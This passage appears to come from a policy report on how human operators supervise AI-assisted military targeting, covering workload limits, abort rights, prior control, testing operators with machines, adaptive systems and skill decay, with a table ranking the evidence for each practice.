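If each drone can work alone for four minutes and then needs one minute of attention, an operator can supervise at most 4 / 1 + 1 = 5 drones. An operator who takes 90 seconds over the same task could manage only three (4 / 1.5 + 1 ≈ 3.7). A command that sets one limit based on the average operator would overload the slower ones. Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes that two drones never need help at once.

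There is good evidence that overload and long watches harm supervision, but much less on where to set limits on workload and watch length. Setting them too low could make boredom worse, and commanders may lift them when they want more targets.

### The right to refuse or abort

Operators of both Patriot and Aegis can halt an automatic engagement, but getting people to use this power is harder than giving it to them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people were less willing to suspend judgement when they had AI advice, even if the advice was wrong. Paying them for accuracy made them more willing, but still less willing than people without the advice.

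A screen that offers only "approve" and "reject" makes supervision depend more on who is supervising. A third option that sends the target back for more information would let operators act on a doubt without having to prove it. Commanders would have to make sure that using this option does not damage anyone's career. US Air Force pilots already have a similar rule in combat training, where anyone can stop an exercise by calling "knock it off".

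The right to refuse is necessary, but it does little to make supervision less dependent on the operator, because sceptical and confident people will probably use it most, while those who defer to the machine or to their commander need it more.

### Deciding some things in advance

Planners can also make some decisions before a mission begins, so that less depends on whoever is on duty. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) call this prior control in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*. In one of their examples, a person sets a rule that a surveillance drone must not fly low over civilians, and the drone follows it by itself. Under real-time control, a person would instead watch the flight and decide what to do when civilians appear.

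The researchers recommend combining prior control, which allows more time to think, with real-time control, which provides more current information. They also propose reusable "team design patterns", which specify what the person does, what the machine does and when a task passes between them. Armed forces already use prior control in some settings. For example, crews let the Dutch-made Goalkeeper naval gun fire by itself only in a well-defined context, against fast incoming missiles in open water.

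Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest evaluating a design by measuring whether people feel in control, whether they have the skill, time and information to decide well, and whether they later consider the team's decisions ethical. They tried an early design with eight soldiers, who walked on a treadmill through a virtual town after an explosion, accompanied by unarmed robot dogs. Some soldiers said that human control was important but should not mean approving many of the robots' actions. They also felt less in control when they could not see what a robot was doing.

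In response, the researchers suggested more prior control, which would reduce the number of approvals. This would move part of the problem from the operator to the planner. A planner's mistake could affect every mission that uses the same rule, and no planner can foresee everything. The trial had no comparison group. It also did not measure how many errors the soldiers caught, which matters because people can feel in control while missing many.

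### Operators as handlers

The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood argues in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) that soldiers should treat opaque AI systems somewhat as handlers treat military dogs. A handler cannot see into a dog's mind but learns from long experience when it is likely to misbehave. Similarly, AI handlers would take part in the system's training, see what data it learns from and try to trick or break it. During an operation, they could halt a strike. Afterwards, they would help technicians find out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining.

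Wood says that the analogy fails in several ways:

- A dog's mistake affects one place, while a networked AI can repeat the same mistake across many weapons.
- Dogs make mistakes because of fear or excitement. An AI fails because of faulty code, bad or poisoned data, or enemy jamming, so handlers have to look for different warning signs.
- A dog's mistake is often specific to one situation, whereas an AI's may reveal a fault in the whole system.
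- Handlers can become too attached. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot.
- Dogs can show sincerity, but it is unclear how an AI could.

To address attachment, Wood proposes pairing a soldier with the software rather than with a particular vehicle, so that losing the vehicle would not mean losing the partner. But this could strengthen the soldier's bond with the software and make the soldier more reluctant to overrule a familiar system.

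Trying to break a system is a good way to learn its limits, and the experiments on error training support this part of the proposal. But Wood reports no test of the whole approach. It would also be hard to apply to software such as Maven, which has too many users for all of them to help train it. An update might change the system enough to make a handler's instincts unreliable. The approach also makes a good result depend more on one person's experience, so a unit could struggle when its handler is ill or leaves. Wood would hold handlers responsible for what their systems do, which is fair only if they have enough time and information to stop a mistake.

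### Trust without better results

Making an AI seem more human can increase trust without improving decisions. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Human-Machine Teams*, by Nijjar, Promnorakid and colleagues, reports preliminary results from two University of Essex experiments supported by Britain's defence laboratory. In each, 20 participants allocated limited resources to cities during a simulated pandemic. In teams of two, the computer adopted the more confident member's choice.

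One AI tended to give each city the larger of the two amounts on offer, and its confidence reflected how good its choices were. A second, "humanised" AI imitated the choices and confidence of earlier human players. Participants trusted the humanised AI more (a median of 75 out of 100, compared with 65), but teams did better with the first. Teams with the humanised AI did better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone.

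This is probably because people's confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right, and the humanised AI's confidence had the same weakness. The team therefore had no good way to tell whose choice to follow. In the other experiment, participants whose AI partner expressed extra confidence gradually became more confident themselves, but no more accurate.

Nijjar and colleagues also looked for personalities that suited each AI. A small neural network used agreeableness and tolerance of ambiguity to separate the best from the worst teams that included the humanised AI, and it classified every team correctly. But there were only ten such teams, so the result could easily be a coincidence and is no basis for matching soldiers with machines.

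### What an agreement rate can hide

Software can record how often each operator agrees with it, but the agreement rate alone may not show how well an operator catches errors. Suppose 95 of a system's 100 recommendations are right, and two operators each approve 95. One might have rejected exactly the five wrong ones, while the other might have rejected five at random, which would catch on average one error in every 400 recommendations. A very high rate is more informative, because someone who approves 99 of those 100 recommendations must have approved at least four wrong ones.

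Logs are more useful if they also record what the operator looked at. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, students who later caught the aid's wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant data for earlier faults, when the aid was still right, compared with 49% for those who missed it. A supervisor could have spotted the risk from such logs before anything went wrong. However, operators who know about the logs may click on data without reading it, and some students in Reichenbach and colleagues' study opened everything and still followed wrong advice.

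The best way to check how well operators catch errors is to insert known ones. Airport security agencies do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and recording which screeners notice them. With only five inserted errors, there is about a 14% chance that an operator who catches 40% of errors in the long run would do at least as well as one who catches 80%. With 20, the chance falls below 1%. A military version would need a reliable way to remove every false target before anyone could attack it.

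### Testing operators and machines together

Armed forces often test the machine and the operator separately. In *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) argue that separate tests are not enough, because testers cannot predict a team's performance from what they know about its members. Ryseff gives the example of a bomb detector that finds many poorly hidden bombs. It may score well when tested alone, but soldiers would have seen most of those bombs anyway. A detector that finds fewer bombs could be more valuable if soldiers would have missed all of them.

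The mix of operators matters as much as the number of trials. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. The table shows how often readers called these scans unremarkable.

| Readers | Without AI | With a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
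| Inexperienced | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 63% | 63% |
| Average | 62% | 44% |

The AI's mistakes had a very large effect on the inexperienced readers and none on the very experienced ones, so the average fall of 18 percentage points doesn't describe any group well. Each group had only three readers, but *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a similar pattern among doctors training in breast imaging.

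A small test can miss the few operators who supervise poorly. If one operator in five is dangerously prone to accept errors, a test with five randomly chosen operators has a 33% chance of including none of them. With 15 operators, the chance falls to about 4%. Testers should therefore include junior, tired and busy operators, and report how many fall below a minimum standard as well as the average.

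A joint test would record how many errors each operator caught, how many good recommendations they rejected, how long decisions took, what they checked and whether they could stop the system in time. Wojton and colleagues would also measure traits, trust, workload, fatigue and attention, which can help explain why a team failed. Repeating part of the test without the machine would show whether the operator could still do the job alone. Such tests are expensive, and people who know they are being watched may be more careful than usual.

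### Adapting to the operator's state

A system could also change its behaviour when an operator is stressed, tired or bored. Wristbands can measure heart rate and sweating, cameras can follow the eyes and face, and electrodes can record brain activity. Software then estimates the operator's state, and the system might slow the flow of targets, suggest a break, alert a colleague or take over some tasks.

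In an experiment published in 2007 by Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, software used bodily signals to detect when people supervising simulated drones had too much to do. Performance improved more when help arrived at those moments than when it arrived at random. It improved most when the researchers set the level of difficulty that triggered help separately for each person, which suggests that adapting help to each operator could reduce differences between operators.

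Detecting workload in a laboratory is easier than recognising an emotion in combat. In a 2018 study of 15 people wearing sensors, Philip Schmidt and colleagues distinguished stress from other states with up to 93% accuracy. But fear, anger, excitement and exercise can all make the heart race. Facial expressions are also poor evidence of emotion. In a 2019 review, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found that angry people scowl less than a third of the time, and that people also scowl for other reasons.

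Even an accurate overload sensor would raise many false alarms. Suppose an operator is dangerously overloaded for 50 of every 1,000 minutes, and the sensor is right 90% of the time whatever the operator's state. It would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two-thirds of the alarms would be wrong.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds. An unnecessary pause before a planned strike matters little. It would be much worse if the system misclassified justified concern about a suspicious recommendation as panic and took the decision away from the operator just when their doubts were most useful. Adaptive systems should therefore respond to stress by giving the operator more time or involving another person, and should not give the machine more authority to attack.

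Simpler methods avoid some of these problems. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), forcing people to pause when they reported high trust reduced over-reliance. Cars already monitor drivers' attention, but *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* notes that drivers can fool some steering-wheel sensors by hanging an object on the wheel.

Privacy is a practical problem as well as an ethical one. If commanders can use stress readings to decide on promotion or fitness to fly, operators have a reason to hide their stress or interfere with the sensors. The EU's AI Act bans most systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, but it exempts medical and safety uses and systems used only for military purposes. Armed forces would therefore need their own rules on who can see the data and how soon to delete it.

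### Keeping the skill to disagree

Operators can catch a machine's errors only if they can still judge the evidence themselves, and relying on the machine for years may erode that skill. Sánchez reviews a study of doctors who look for precancerous growths during colonoscopies. After AI became routine, they found at least one growth in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study compared results before and after the change, so differences between the patients might explain part of the fall.

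*Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* warns that good results with AI can hide a decline in the user's own ability, and that newcomers may never acquire the skill. An army could then have a generation of officers who are allowed to reject an AI's recommendation but cannot tell when they should.

The obvious remedy is regular practice without the machine. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often for this reason. Armed forces could do the same in exercises, where doing without the machine for a time would not put lives at risk. There is little evidence on how much practice is enough.

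### Which practices have the best evidence?

The ranking below is a judgement of how well studies show that each practice helps operators catch more errors, not of how important the practice is. For instance, the right to refuse has little experimental support, but the other practices are of little use to an operator who has to approve everything.

| Practice, from strongest to weakest evidence | Evidence | Use |
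|---|---|---|
| Training with machine errors | Controlled experiments with large effects but few participants, all students | Routine for airline pilots; recommended for military AI |
| Deciding first and other forcing methods | Controlled experiments with mixed results | Recommended |
| Second review | A large medical trial of targeted review; little benefit from pairs in a flight simulation | In use on Aegis ships and targeting staffs |
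| Limits on workload and shifts | Good evidence of the harm from overload and long watches, little on the right limits | Duty limits in use; limits on the pace of approvals recommended |
| Adapting to the operator's state | Small laboratory experiments | In use in cars; experimental for military operators |
| Testing operators and machines together | Good evidence that averages mislead, but no trial of whether testing improves supervision | Recommended |
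| Logs and inserted errors | One small experiment linking earlier checks to errors caught | In use at airports; recommended for military AI |
| Practice without the machine | A before-and-after study of skill loss, but no good test of the remedy | Encouraged in aviation; recommended for military AI |
| Right to refuse or abort | Little direct evidence | Built into Patriot and Aegis |
| Prior control | A trial with eight soldiers that did not measure errors | In use for some defensive weapons |
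| Humans as handlers | An argument by analogy | Proposed |
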